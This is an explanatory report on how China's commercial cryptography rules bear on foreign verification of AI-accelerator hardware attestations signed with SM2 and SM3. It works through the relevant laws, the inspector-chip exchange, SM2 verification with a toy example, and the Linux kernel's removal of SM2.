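# China's commercial cryptography rules and the cross-border verification of hardware attestations

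## What a hardware attestation is and where Chinese cryptography enters it

A hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement about its own identity and the software it runs. The chip produces the statement on request, using a private key stored in its silicon, and anyone with the right public keys can check it remotely. Attestation is usually used commercially, to give a company evidence that a rented server is running the expected program before the company sends it confidential data. It could also support international agreements on AI, because an outside party could use it to check the identity and software of accelerators (the processors that train and run large AI models).

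Suppose a state has agreed to limit its AI computing. An inspector abroad queries an accelerator in a Chinese data centre, receives a short signed report, and has to decide whether to accept it. Many non-Chinese chips would sign such a report with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm standardised in the United States. A Chinese chip may instead sign with SM2 and hash with SM3. Both are among the algorithms the Chinese state specified for commercial cryptography, its legal category for cryptography that protects information other than state secrets.

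### The state of US-China talks

No such inspection regime exists. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, which is much less than letting inspectors query chips.

The current diplomacy began in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce counts that month's talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and places them under the existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met at the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026)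 reported that the resulting "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments. The quoted passages agree in substance on an exchange of views about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Neither passage mentions chips, inspectors or limits on computing.

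Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange on testing comes closest to verification, but it concerns models, not the hardware they run on.

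Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit contains that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether the two sides met that day.

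The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Relations have worsened in the meantime. Washington has tightened its curbs on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, and Beijing has called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA.

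The inspector is therefore hypothetical, although researchers have published proposals for verifying AI agreements and some of the obstacles would be the same under any treaty. There is also a practical reason to start with Chinese chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip that US licences allow them, while they try to build their own "chip stack". He was defending American chip policy, so he had an interest in saying this, but if he is right, an agreement covering Chinese data centres would have to deal with Chinese accelerators.

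### One exchange between an inspector and a chip

A hardware attestation relies on a secret that the manufacturer gives each chip in the factory, for instance by fusing it into the die. The device key comes from this secret. It is a private signing key held inside that one chip, and it has a matching public key. The private key turns a message into a digital signature, and the public key lets anyone check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Someone who knows only the public key cannot feasibly forge a signature.

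The inspector needs some reason to believe that a public key belongs to a real accelerator and not to a laptop imitating one. The manufacturer provides that reason by signing the key. The manufacturer's own signing key, which it has to guard closely, is called the root key. The root key might sign an intermediate key for one product line, and the intermediate key then signs the public half of each device key. This sequence of signed public keys is the certificate chain. An inspector with the genuine root public key can check every chip whose chain leads back to it.

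The last component is the hash, a function that turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the input produces a very different string, and nobody should be able to find two inputs that produce the same string. When the accelerator starts up, it hashes the firmware it loads. The result, called a measurement, identifies that exact version of the firmware.

The exchange itself is short:

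1. The inspector draws a fresh random value, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts together a report that contains its identity, its measurements and the challenge.
3. The chip hashes the report and signs the hash with its device key.
4. The data centre sends back the report, the signature and the certificate chain.
5. The inspector follows the chain from the root key down to the device key, checks the signature on the report, confirms that the challenge is the one just sent, and looks up the measurements in a list of approved values.

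The challenge prevents the data centre from recording one good report while the chip is running approved firmware and replaying it for years. The certificate chain prevents it from inventing a key pair and signing whatever it likes. The measurement is useless without the list of approved values, because a hash only identifies a version of the software that somebody has already examined and does not describe what is in it. The inspector therefore needs to decide beforehand which firmware is acceptable.

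Commercial processors already work along these lines. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) surveys the main designs and traces a full exchange for Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which reached mass-market processors in 2015. The verifier sends its challenge to an application inside an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. The application writes down its claims about itself and places a hash of them in a local report. A special enclave supplied by Intel, the only one with access to the signing key, checks the local report and signs it, and the application passes the signed version back to the verifier. An accelerator also needs to keep the signing key separate from the code being examined, because firmware with free use of the device key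 could sign a false measurement.

Some differences between these designs would matter more to an arms inspector than to a cloud customer. Intel's original scheme used group signatures, which identify a group of signers rather than a single processor. This protects privacy, but from these signatures alone an inspector could not tell whether a thousand answers came from a thousand chips or from one. AMD fuses a secret that it issues into the processor. The first two versions of its technology could attest only while a virtual machine was starting up. The third also lets the virtual machine request a report later, which is closer to what a surprise inspection would need. Arm's TrustZone, a security feature found in many consumer devices, has no built-in attestation, although researchers have proposed protocols that add it. A chip described as "secure hardware" on its data sheet may therefore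 be unable to answer a challenge. The survey covers general-purpose processors, but makers of accelerators face the same choices.

### SM2, SM3 and SM4

The exchange does not depend on a particular hash or signature algorithm, as long as the chip and the inspector use the same ones. The Chinese algorithms have the prefix SM, for ShangMi, the Chinese shorthand for commercial cryptography. *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3*, by Yang (2021) of the Chinese company Ant Group, is the clearest short account of them in English. It specifies how to use the algorithms in TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic.

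| Algorithm | Function | Familiar counterpart | Chinese national standard | ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Digital signatures, key exchange, public-key encryption | ECDSA, for signatures | GB/T 32918.2-2016 | 14888-3, November 2018 |
| SM3 | Hash with a 256-bit output | SHA-256 | GB/T 32905-2016 | 10118-3, October 2018 |
| SM4 | Block cipher with a 128-bit key | AES | GB/T 32907-2016 | 18033-3, still in progress in March 2021 |

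Yang dates the three national standards to March 2017, although their numbers include the year 2016. SM2 is older, since in November 2012 the State Cryptography Administration, which regulates cryptography and reviews algorithms in China, issued a specification for applying it. The international standardization of SM4 appears to have finished after Yang wrote, because the undated documentation of openEuler, a Chinese open-source operating system, describes all the publicly available Chinese algorithms as part of ISO/IEC standards.

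International standardisation lets a foreign engineer build the inspector's checker from a document published in Geneva, without relying on a Chinese supplier for the specification or the code. It does not establish how strong the algorithms are or oblige anyone to adopt them, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, expressly declined to endorse their use in that protocol. Yang stated in 2021 that none of the three had known weak keys or security issues, but the statement is a single sentence in a document whose listed contributors all worked at Ant Group or Peking University.

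For verification, the most important point is that the specifications are public. openEuler also lists Chinese algorithms whose specifications are unpublished, including SM1 and SM7. An outsider could not independently check any part of an attestation that depended on an unpublished algorithm.

An attestation needs a signature and a hash, so the inspector has to deal with SM2 and SM3. These algorithms can also appear in the certificate chain, where every certificate is signed. If the manufacturer's root key is an SM2 key, the inspector needs SM2 to check the chain before reaching the report. Yang's TLS profile similarly requires a server to present an SM2 public key in a certificate that the issuer has signed with SM2 and SM3.

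Chinese cryptography can also enter through the measurements. openEuler supports SM3 hashes and SM2 signatures in secure boot, which checks software before a machine runs it, and in the part of the kernel that measures files. openEuler is server software, not accelerator firmware, but it shows that these algorithms can be used at low levels of a system. If an accelerator measures its firmware with SM3, an inspector whose list of approved values contains SHA-256 hashes cannot compare the two, even when both hashes come from the same file, because there is no way to convert one into the other. The inspector would need either a copy of the firmware to hash again or a list of SM3 values from a trustworthy source.

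SM4 is a lesser concern because it is used for encryption, and neither the challenge nor the signed report has to be secret for the inspector to verify the report. The inspector needs SM4 only to access the evidence, if the data centre will only send the report over an SM4-encrypted channel or stores logs the inspector wants to read on an SM4-encrypted disk. openEuler supports SM4 for both purposes.

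How often this will come up depends on what Chinese law requires of chipmakers. Yang wrote that the SM algorithms "are becoming mandatory in China", but a remark in a technical specification is not enough to establish whether the requirement covers accelerators in commercial data centres.

### Checking, proving and permission

The inspector's decision involves three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

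The inspector can calculate whether an SM2 signature is valid from the signature, the report, the public key and the correct conventions for encoding them. Laboratories in Beijing and Geneva will get the same result.

A valid signature proves only that someone applied a particular private key to a particular string of bytes. It does not prove that the key is still inside the accelerator, that the chip measured its firmware correctly, or that the manufacturer never used its root key to certify a device key that belongs to no chip. The same limits apply to an American chip that signs with ECDSA, so replacing SM2 with a more familiar algorithm would not remove them.

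The law may restrict the check in two ways. Governments regulate cryptographic products, and software that verifies SM2 signatures may count as one. The data centre may also need approval before it sends technical data about its machines to a foreigner, so an inspector with a working verifier and good reason to trust the chip could still have no lawful way to obtain the report.

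## Finding out whether Chinese law requires a chip to use SM2, SM3 and SM4

Chinese law makes SM2, SM3 and SM4 compulsory only indirectly, through standards, product certification and security assessments. Neither China's Cryptography Law nor the main regulations under it name the three algorithms. The requirement applies to only some of the systems that a chip might serve, so two identical accelerators can fall under different rules, and an inspector first has to find out whose system each one belongs to.

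Whether Chinese law requires these algorithms affects what negotiators could ask for. If a private laboratory uses SM2 by choice, or because its supplier built the chip that way, they could ask for ECDSA signatures instead. If Chinese rules require the laboratory to use SM2, the foreign side would have to learn to check SM2 signatures or persuade Beijing to grant an exemption.

### The Cryptography Law

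China's basic statute on cryptography is the *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since 1 January 2020. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted it. NPC Observer's page on the law's history, *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists the 2019 text as current.

The law sorts cryptography into three categories according to what it protects. Core cryptography protects state secrets up to top secret, and common cryptography protects them up to secret. Commercial cryptography protects all other information, including almost everything an ordinary company handles. Core and common cryptography are themselves state secrets, so a foreign inspector can usefully ask only about commercial cryptography.

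By default, companies and individuals "may use" this third category, commercial cryptography, but don't have to, and certification is voluntary. Firms that make or sell it must follow mandatory national standards and any standards they have published themselves, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones.

Two articles make exceptions to this. Article 26 covers products that bear on national security, people's livelihood or the public interest. The authorities list these products in a catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products, and a qualified body must test and certify them before anyone may sell them. Article 27 covers critical information infrastructure, the systems that Chinese authorities have designated as vital. Operators must protect it with commercial cryptography ["if so required by relevant laws, administrative regulations,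 and State provisions"](Cryptography Law) and must have the security of that cryptography assessed.

None of the Cryptography Law's 44 articles names an algorithm, so an operator could not learn from the law alone whether ECDSA is acceptable. The claim that the law requires SM2 is at best shorthand for a longer argument.

### How the SM algorithms become binding

The State Council, China's cabinet, revised its *Commercial Cryptography Regulations* in April 2023, and the revision took effect on 1 July. Shortly before it did, Sek (2023) wrote in *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* that it was still unclear whether Chinese algorithms would be mandatory in some cases, and that he expected regulators to clarify this. The Regulations don't name any algorithms either, so they leave the question open.

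These regulations set two conditions for critical information infrastructure that other rules require to use commercial cryptography. Its cryptographic products and services must have passed testing and certification, and its algorithms, protocols and key management must have passed a review by the State Cryptography Administration. The wording doesn't exclude foreign algorithms, but the administration also issued China's specification for applying SM2.

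Standards specify what the reviewers and assessors look for. The main one is *GB/T 39786-2021*, the national baseline for using cryptography in information systems. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, and GM/T an industry standard for cryptography. Fu Guangrui, Zhou Qi and Tan Minghui, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, quote the baseline's fifth clause in an undated article on foreign cryptographic products. The clause calls for algorithms that comply with the law and with Chinese national and industry standards on cryptography. SM2, SM3 and SM4 have such standards, but the algorithms in a foreign product may not conform to any.

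Recommended standards are not binding by themselves, but this one is enforced through the cryptography security assessment, which checks whether a system uses cryptography compliantly, correctly and effectively. Order No. 3, which the State Cryptography Administration issued in September 2023, makes the assessment compulsory for every network or information system that other rules require to use commercial cryptography. These can include systems that are not critical information infrastructure. Assessors work from the standards, and a new system that fails is not allowed to start operating until its operator has reworked it.

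The State Cryptography Administration's *Testing and Evaluation Requirements for Information System Cryptography Application* (2021) shows how an assessor would treat a foreign algorithm. For items such as the integrity of data in transit, the assessor asks three things:

1. Do the algorithms and techniques comply with the general requirements?
2. Do the products, services and key management comply?
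3. Does the system have a suitable cryptographic mechanism, and does it work?

If the answer to the third question is "no", the item fails. If the mechanism works but the algorithm does not comply, the item "partially complies". A working ECDSA signature would therefore partially comply, and the assessor would then do an overall evaluation and a risk analysis before reaching a conclusion. The system's owner decides whether the assessment includes clauses worded with "can". For clauses worded with "should", the assessor looks at the operator's cryptography plan, which may describe other ways of controlling the risk. A newer national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 43206-2023* (2023), took effect in April 2024 and is also only recommended.

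Fu, Zhou and Tan put the question anonymously to cryptography regulators, the industry's standards committee and several testing bodies. They were told that a product without Chinese algorithms might well fail certification or the assessment, depending on the technical evaluation and the experts' view. This account is second-hand and the lawyers do not name the officials, but it fits the scoring rules, which also point to a real risk of failure rather than an outright ban. The examples they were given included SM1, an unpublished Chinese algorithm, so complying with the Chinese rules does not guarantee that an outsider can check the result.

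Product certification is a separate question, and it involves two catalogues that are easy to confuse. Under the Regulations, the market regulator and the State Cryptography Administration must publish a certification catalogue for commercial cryptography, along with the technical rules for certifying products. Certification under that scheme is generally voluntary. Products in the other catalogue, which covers critical network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products, must be certified before they can be sold. An inspector who hears that a chip is "in the catalogue" should ask which catalogue is meant.

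Testing laboratories apply GM/T 0028 to cryptographic modules and GM/T 0008 to security chips, according to promotional material from the laboratory DPLSLab (2026). Fu, Zhou and Tan say a cryptographic product can be software, a chip, a module, a circuit board, a complete machine or a whole system. A certificate may therefore cover only one component of a larger machine. An operator might meet the rules by placing a certified security chip beside an uncertified accelerator, and the signing key could then be outside the processor the inspector cares about. The certificate should show which component the laboratory tested.

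### Order No. 5 and critical information infrastructure

The strictest rules are in Order No. 5, which the State Cryptography Administration issued in June 2025 with China's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security. Since 1 August 2025, it has governed the use of commercial cryptography in all designated critical information infrastructure. Under the Cryptography Law and the 2023 Regulations, the duty applied to infrastructure that some other rule required to use cryptography. Order No. 5 applies its conditions to all designated infrastructure, so operators appear to have little room to argue that no such rule covers them.

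Article 9 repeats the two conditions from the Regulations, that products and services be certified and that algorithms have passed the State Cryptography Administration's review. It does not name SM2. Read literally, it covers every algorithm the infrastructure uses for commercial cryptography, so an operator could not make an unreviewed ECDSA signature compliant by adding an SM2 signature next to it.

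The operator first draws up a cryptography plan for the system and has it assessed, and may not build from a plan that fails. It needs a second assessment before the system starts operating and at least one a year after that. It can carry out the assessments itself or hire an accredited testing body.

A new system that fails its assessment has to stay offline while the operator reworks it. A system already in service that fails also needs reworking, but it may keep running if the operator takes measures to keep it secure in the meantime. Infrastructure that was running before August 2025 goes straight into the yearly assessment cycle. An inspector could therefore find an older foreign chip in designated infrastructure even though the operator is acting lawfully.

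An operator in breach first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, it faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the managers directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These sums are small for a large data centre, and a ban on switching on a new system would probably matter more to its owner. Using an unreviewed algorithm is a separate breach from failing the assessment, so a partial mark from the assessor would not necessarily protect the operator.

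### Who has the duty, and whether it covers attestation

The duties in Order No. 5 and Order No. 3 fall on operators. An operator may breach Article 9 by installing an accelerator that uses ECDSA in designated infrastructure, but the company that designed the chip does not breach it by including ECDSA. The rule still affects chipmakers, because customers such as power companies and banks have good reason to refuse a product that could delay their assessments.

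The chipmaker itself must follow any mandatory national standard that covers its product, and it must have the product certified before sale if it is in the compulsory catalogue. Under the Cryptography Law, the authorities can confiscate uncertified products in that catalogue and the proceeds of selling them. They can also impose a fine of up to three times the illegal gains if those gains are at least 100,000 yuan. Under the 2023 Regulations, anyone who uses commercial cryptography to provide electronic certification services also needs official approval. The Regulations do not define these services, and it is uncertain whether a manufacturer that signs its own chips' device keys is providing one.

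It is less clear whether the operator's duty covers attestation. Article 10 of Order No. 5 requires operators to use commercial cryptography when they store, use or transmit personal information or the two classes of sensitive data that Chinese law calls "core" and "important". An attestation need not contain any such data, so Article 10 alone would not require a chip to produce one or to sign it with SM2.

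Article 9 is broader because it applies to the cryptography that the infrastructure uses and does not mention data. The Cryptography Law defines cryptography to include "security authentication" as well as encryption, and a signed report that authenticates a chip easily fits that definition. At protection levels 3 and 4, the assessment standard also has assessors check how a system authenticates equipment that connects to its internal network from outside.

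However, none of the law, the Regulations or the two orders mentions hardware attestation, so an operator could still argue for a narrower reading. Article 5 of Order No. 5 requires operators to use commercial cryptography to protect the infrastructure. If the data centre relies on attestation to decide which servers may receive sensitive data, the signature is part of that protection and Article 9 very probably applies. If the chip signs reports only for a foreign inspector, the operator could argue that Article 9 does not apply because the signature protects the agreement, not the infrastructure. A cautious operator would want the State Cryptography Administration's answer in writing before relying on that argument.

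### Classifying a chip

An inspector can work through the rules in this order:

1. Does the system handle state secrets? If so, core or common cryptography applies, and commercial cryptography will not settle how the chip has to sign.
2. Have the authorities designated the system as critical information infrastructure? If so, Order No. 5 applies.
3. Is it a government information system? If so, the rules for government IT projects may add requirements.
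4. If it is neither, what grade does the network have under China's graded protection scheme, which sets security requirements according to a network's importance?
5. Is the chip in the compulsory product catalogue, or does a mandatory national standard cover its use?
6. What do the product certificate and the latest assessment report say about the algorithms in use?

Examining the chip cannot settle the second question, because designation is an official decision about a system. A data centre may also rent the same accelerator to a games company one month and to a critical infrastructure operator the next, so its classification can change even if nobody moves it. The sixth question has the best documentary evidence, because Order No. 3 requires operators to file the assessment report with the authorities within 30 days, and those that assess themselves must keep it for at least six years.

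#### A private AI laboratory

Order No. 5 does not apply to a company that trains models on its own accelerators, holds no state secrets and has no designated infrastructure. Under the Cryptography Law, such a company is free to choose its cryptography.

A laboratory with a high grade under the graded protection scheme might come under pressure to use SM2 even if nobody has designated it as critical. The 2023 Regulations require all network operators to use commercial cryptography as the scheme demands. Operators that refuse to correct a breach, or whose breach endangers network security, face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Fu, Zhou and Tan report that the scheme's main standard, GB/T 22239-2019, calls for Chinese cryptographic standards and officially approved products at levels 2, 3 and 4. A draft regulation they cite would also require networks at level 3 and above to undergo the cryptography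 security assessment.

The law does not generally require SM2 attestation in a private laboratory, but the inspector should ask for the network's grade before relying on this. The best evidence that foreign attestation is possible in practice comes from a company much larger than most laboratories.

Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* (2026) explains how to rent a machine in Beijing that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia accelerators, and how to verify its accelerators. The customer installs Nvidia's driver and runs a program that checks the accelerator's report against Nvidia's certificate chain and reference values. In the sample output, every check succeeds. On machines with eight accelerators, the customer also loads an ECDSA module into the operating system before Nvidia's driver starts, but none of the instructions in the guide involve loading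 SM2 or SM3.

One of China's largest cloud companies openly offers the service in Beijing and updated its public instructions in March 2026, seven months after Order No. 5 took effect. That is hard to reconcile with a universal mandate. It also suggests that regulators do not treat the graded-protection standard as a general ban on foreign attestation, since a large public cloud is unlikely to be in the lowest grade.

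The fact that a service is on sale does not show that every customer may use it for every purpose. A private developer can rent the machine without becoming an operator of critical infrastructure, but a bank that ran a designated payment system on it would still have to satisfy Article 9. Being on sale also does not mean that anyone has ruled that the product complies with the law. Yang's remark that the SM algorithms "are becoming mandatory in China" reasonably describes part of the market, but it is too broad as a statement about all chips.

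#### Designated critical infrastructure

Suppose a power grid operator uses accelerators to forecast demand, in a system that the authorities have designated. Energy is one of the sectors in the official definition, along with communications, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government and the defence industry. Systems in these sectors are not designated automatically, because designation depends on how much harm a failure or data leak could do.

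The inspector should expect SM2 signatures and SM3 hashes here, because the operator needs certified products and reviewed algorithms, and the assessors will check the system against Chinese standards. Foreign algorithms are possible, since no article in the rules names the permitted ones, but the operator would have to show that the State Cryptography Administration had reviewed them. For attestation, this conclusion is firm if the operator uses it to secure its own system and less certain if the attestation reports serve only the inspector.

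#### A government data centre

If a government system is also critical infrastructure, Order No. 5 applies in full, and Article 24 adds the 2019 national rules for government IT projects. The officials who approve and buy the system can require Chinese algorithms in its specification, and a supplier that wants the contract has to provide them even if no statute names SM2. The officials have less freedom over brands, since inspectors who check compliance with Order No. 5 may not make an operator buy from a particular company.

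*The Application Practice of Cryptography Technology Standards in Government Affairs Cloud* describes a government cloud built to the third level of GB/T 39786. The cloud uses commercial cryptography for physical security, networks, equipment, applications and key management. Using cryptography for equipment is close to attestation, but this is one project, and other government data centres may differ.

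SM2 is therefore the safe assumption for a government data centre that holds no state secrets. The rules are generally strict, but under the 2023 Regulations a state organ that breaks them does not face the fines that a company would. The authorities can order it to correct the breach and, in serious cases, recommend disciplinary action against the officials responsible. If part of the data centre handles state secrets, the inspector should treat that part separately, because its cryptography may itself be secret.

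### Rule changes in 2026

These verdicts could change soon. On 20 November 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard on the use of cryptography in critical information infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The draft sets technical and management requirements for operators. The most important questions for an inspector will be whether the final version is mandatory or recommended and whether it specifies algorithms for authenticating hardware.

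Chinese regulators are willing to use mandatory standards for cryptography. Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sought comments on one for vehicles in August. That standard would not govern accelerators in data centres, but a similar one for servers or AI chips would place a duty directly on manufacturers and could change the answer for the private laboratory from a qualified "no" to "yes".

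An amended Cybersecurity Law has also been in force since 1 January. The investor news site CFi.CN (2026) reports that assessors now rate a system at level 3 or above as high-risk if it stores important data without cryptographic protection. It was summarising a research note that favoured encryption companies, so its account of how strictly assessors apply the rule deserves some caution. The reported change concerns stored data and does not clarify the status of attestation signatures.

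## Checking an SM2 signature and reading its key formats

An inspector who queries an accelerator in designated Chinese infrastructure should expect an SM2 signature. Checking one takes about as much arithmetic as checking an ECDSA signature, and the software is public. The difficulty is in matching the signer's conventions, because a program that assumes the wrong user ID, hash or byte layout will reject a genuine signature as if it were forged.

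### SM2 and ECDSA side by side

Both algorithms work on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime p. A geometric rule combines any two points into a third, called their sum. Adding k copies of a fixed starting point G gives the point kG, and these multiples repeat after n steps. Computing kG from k is fast, but on a well-chosen curve with a large n, nobody knows a practical way to recover k from kG.

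The device key is a secret number d, and the matching public key is the point P = dG. To sign, the chip hashes the message M to a number e, draws the secret number k, and computes the signature, which is a pair of numbers, r and s. In the table below, x(kG) is the x-coordinate of kG, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. Z is an extra hash that only SM2 uses. The arithmetic on e, r and s is modulo n, so dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse modulo n.

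| Step | SM2 | ECDSA |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the message | e = SM3(Z ‖ M) | e = hash(M) |
| Compute r | r = e + x(kG) | r = x(kG) |
| Compute s | s = (k − rd) / (1 + d) | s = (e + rd) / k |
| Verifier prepares | t = r + s | u = e/s and v = r/s |
| Verifier accepts if | e + x(sG + tP) = r | x(uG + vP) = r |

The SM2 check works because the formula for s rearranges to k = s + (r + s)d = s + td, so sG + tP = (s + td)G = kG.

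The verifier therefore computes the same point kG as the signer without learning k. ECDSA verification also computes kG, but with a different formula. SM2 adds the hash e into r, while ECDSA puts it into s, so a program written for one algorithm cannot check the other's signatures even if both use the same curve. The signer must keep k secret in both, since anyone who learns it can work out d from the signature.

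An SM2 verifier must also reject any signature whose r or s is outside the range from 1 to n − 1. The verifier must reject a signature if t is zero as well, because the public key would then not affect the result. Choosing a curve is simpler than in ECDSA because Yang permits only one for SM2, defined over a 256-bit prime field, so the two sides do not need to negotiate one.

### A worked example

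A tiny curve is enough to follow every step by hand. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 over the integers modulo 17, with G = (5, 1) and n = 19. The example needs four multiples of G:

| 5G | 6G | 9G | 16G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (7, 6) | (10, 11) |

Let the device key be d = 5, which makes the public key P = 5G = (9, 16). The message hashes to e = 4 and the chip draws k = 6. It then signs:

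1. kG = 6G = (16, 13), so x(kG) = 16.
2. r = 4 + 16 = 20, which is 1 modulo 19.
3. s = (6 − 1 × 5) / (1 + 5) = 1/6. Since 6 × 16 = 96, which is 1 modulo 19, dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 16, and s = 16.

The signature is the pair (1, 16). The inspector has this pair, the public key and the message, but neither d nor k, and checks it as follows:

1. t = 1 + 16 = 17.
2. sG = 16G = (10, 11).
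3. tP = 17P = (7, 6). The inspector gets this by adding P to itself. A reader who knows that P = 5G can confirm it, since 17 × 5 = 85, which is 9 modulo 19, and 9G = (7, 6).
4. The line through (10, 11) and (7, 6) has slope (6 − 11)/(7 − 10) = 5/3, which is 13 modulo 17. The sum of the two points has x = 13² − 10 − 7 = 152, which is 16 modulo 17.
5. e + x = 4 + 16 = 20, which is 1 modulo 19. This equals r, so the signature is valid.

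The x-coordinate in step 4 matches the one the chip computed from kG, as expected from the algebra. With the same d, k and e, an ECDSA signer would have produced the pair (16, 14), which would fail the SM2 check.

If the inspector had hashed the message to 7 instead of 4, steps 1 to 4 would have given the same point, because none of them uses the hash e. Only the last step would have failed, since 7 + 16 is 4 modulo 19, not 1. A wrong user ID causes this kind of failure.

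### The user ID and Z

An ECDSA signer hashes the message alone. An SM2 signer first computes Z, a hash of several facts about the signer, and then hashes Z followed by the message. The inputs to Z, in order, are:

| Field | Length in bytes |
|---|---|
| Length of the user ID, in bits | 2 |
| User ID | 16 for the default |
| Curve coefficients a and b | 32 each |
| Coordinates of G | 32 each |
| Coordinates of the signer's public key | 32 each |

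With the default ID, the signer hashes 210 bytes to get Z. This step ties the signature to one ID, one curve and one public key, so nobody can present it as a signature under another key.

The user ID could be a name or an email address, but it is usually the placeholder 1234567812345678, from the State Cryptography Administration's 2012 specification. The placeholder is sixteen text characters, so its first byte is hexadecimal 31, the code for "1". A programmer who reads it as eight bytes of hexadecimal (12, 34 and so on) will compute the wrong Z.

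A single wrong character in the ID has the same effect. gmsm's *SM2 Elliptic Curve Public Key Cryptography Algorithm*, the guide to an open-source Go library, in one place prints the default ID with a stray "@" at the end, although its sample code has the right value. The guide also gives a public key, the message "ShangMi SM2 Sign Standard" and a signature that the library accepts. A user who copied the ID from the guide's prose would feed a different Z into SM3, get an unrelated e and reject the valid signature.

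The right ID also depends on what the signature is for. Components in a server can exchange signed reports through SPDM, a protocol set out in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2024). DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. Its protocol uses an ID that neither TLS nor the 2012 default would suggest:

| What the signer is signing | User ID |
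|---|---|
| A certificate | 1234567812345678 by default, but the issuer may choose another |
| A TLS 1.3 handshake | TLSv1.3+GM+Cipher+Suite |
| An SPDM message | Empty, with a length of zero |

The inspector may therefore need two IDs for one report, the issuer's for the certificate chain and the empty one for the report itself. One sample function in the gmsm guide replaces an empty ID with the default, which is reasonable elsewhere but would make every genuine SPDM signature fail verification.

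SM2 lets the inspector diagnose such failures. Because sG + tP does not depend on the hash, the inspector can rearrange the last equation to get e = r − x(sG + tP). In the toy example this gives 1 − 16 = −15, which is 4 modulo 19, the value the chip used. The inspector can then compare e with the hash of the report under each plausible ID. Any pair of numbers gives some value of e, so the result is informative only if it matches one of those hashes. Writing the ID into the agreement is safer than having to guess it.

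### Why the Linux kernel removed SM2

Z has caused trouble for experienced programmers too. According to the Linux kernel's history, Tianjia Zhang of Alibaba contributed its SM2 code in September 2020. Herbert Xu, the maintainer of the kernel's cryptographic code, removed it in June 2024 but left SM3 in place. In *crypto: sm2 - Remove sm2 algorithm* (2024), he wrote that the way SM2 computes its digest did not fit the kernel's system for handling public keys, and that nobody had proposed a solution. He did not claim that SM2 was weak, and he was open to a new version that fitted the system.

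Most signature algorithms let a program hash a message before looking up the signer's key, but SM2 needs the signer's public key before hashing can start, because the key is part of Z. Xu had tried to accommodate this in June 2023 by moving the special hashing step into the code that prepares a certificate's digest, according to the Linux kernel's commit log.

The deleted code shows why that wasn't enough. When preparing a certificate, it computes Z from that certificate's own public key. This is correct for a root certificate, which the manufacturer signs with the matching private key. But an ordinary certificate is signed by its issuer, so Z should contain the issuer's public key. The kernel would have computed the wrong Z for a device certificate and rejected a genuine signature. Two other parts of the kernel, which handle signed messages and files, also accepted SM2 signatures but had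 no step for computing Z.

Huawei tried to return SM2 to the kernel with four patches, which Gu Bowen (2025) proposed on 30 June 2025 in *Reintroduce the sm2 algorithm*. The first two restored general code for large-number and elliptic-curve arithmetic that the kernel had also dropped, the third reworked SM2 to fit a newer signature interface, and the fourth added checking of certificates signed with SM2 and SM3. The patches added 3,447 lines across 24 files. When another developer asked why the kernel had removed the code, Gu cited the coupling between hashing and verification, and Xu's 2023 change, which had the side effect of leaving SM2 unable to do some of its verification.

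Jason Donenfeld (2025), a kernel developer who reviewed the patches, objected to more than the code. He wrote that he was "less than enthusiastic" and admitted a bias against "national flag algorithms", meaning those that a state promotes as its own. Gu replied on 10 July 2025, but it is unclear whether the maintainers ever accepted the patches.

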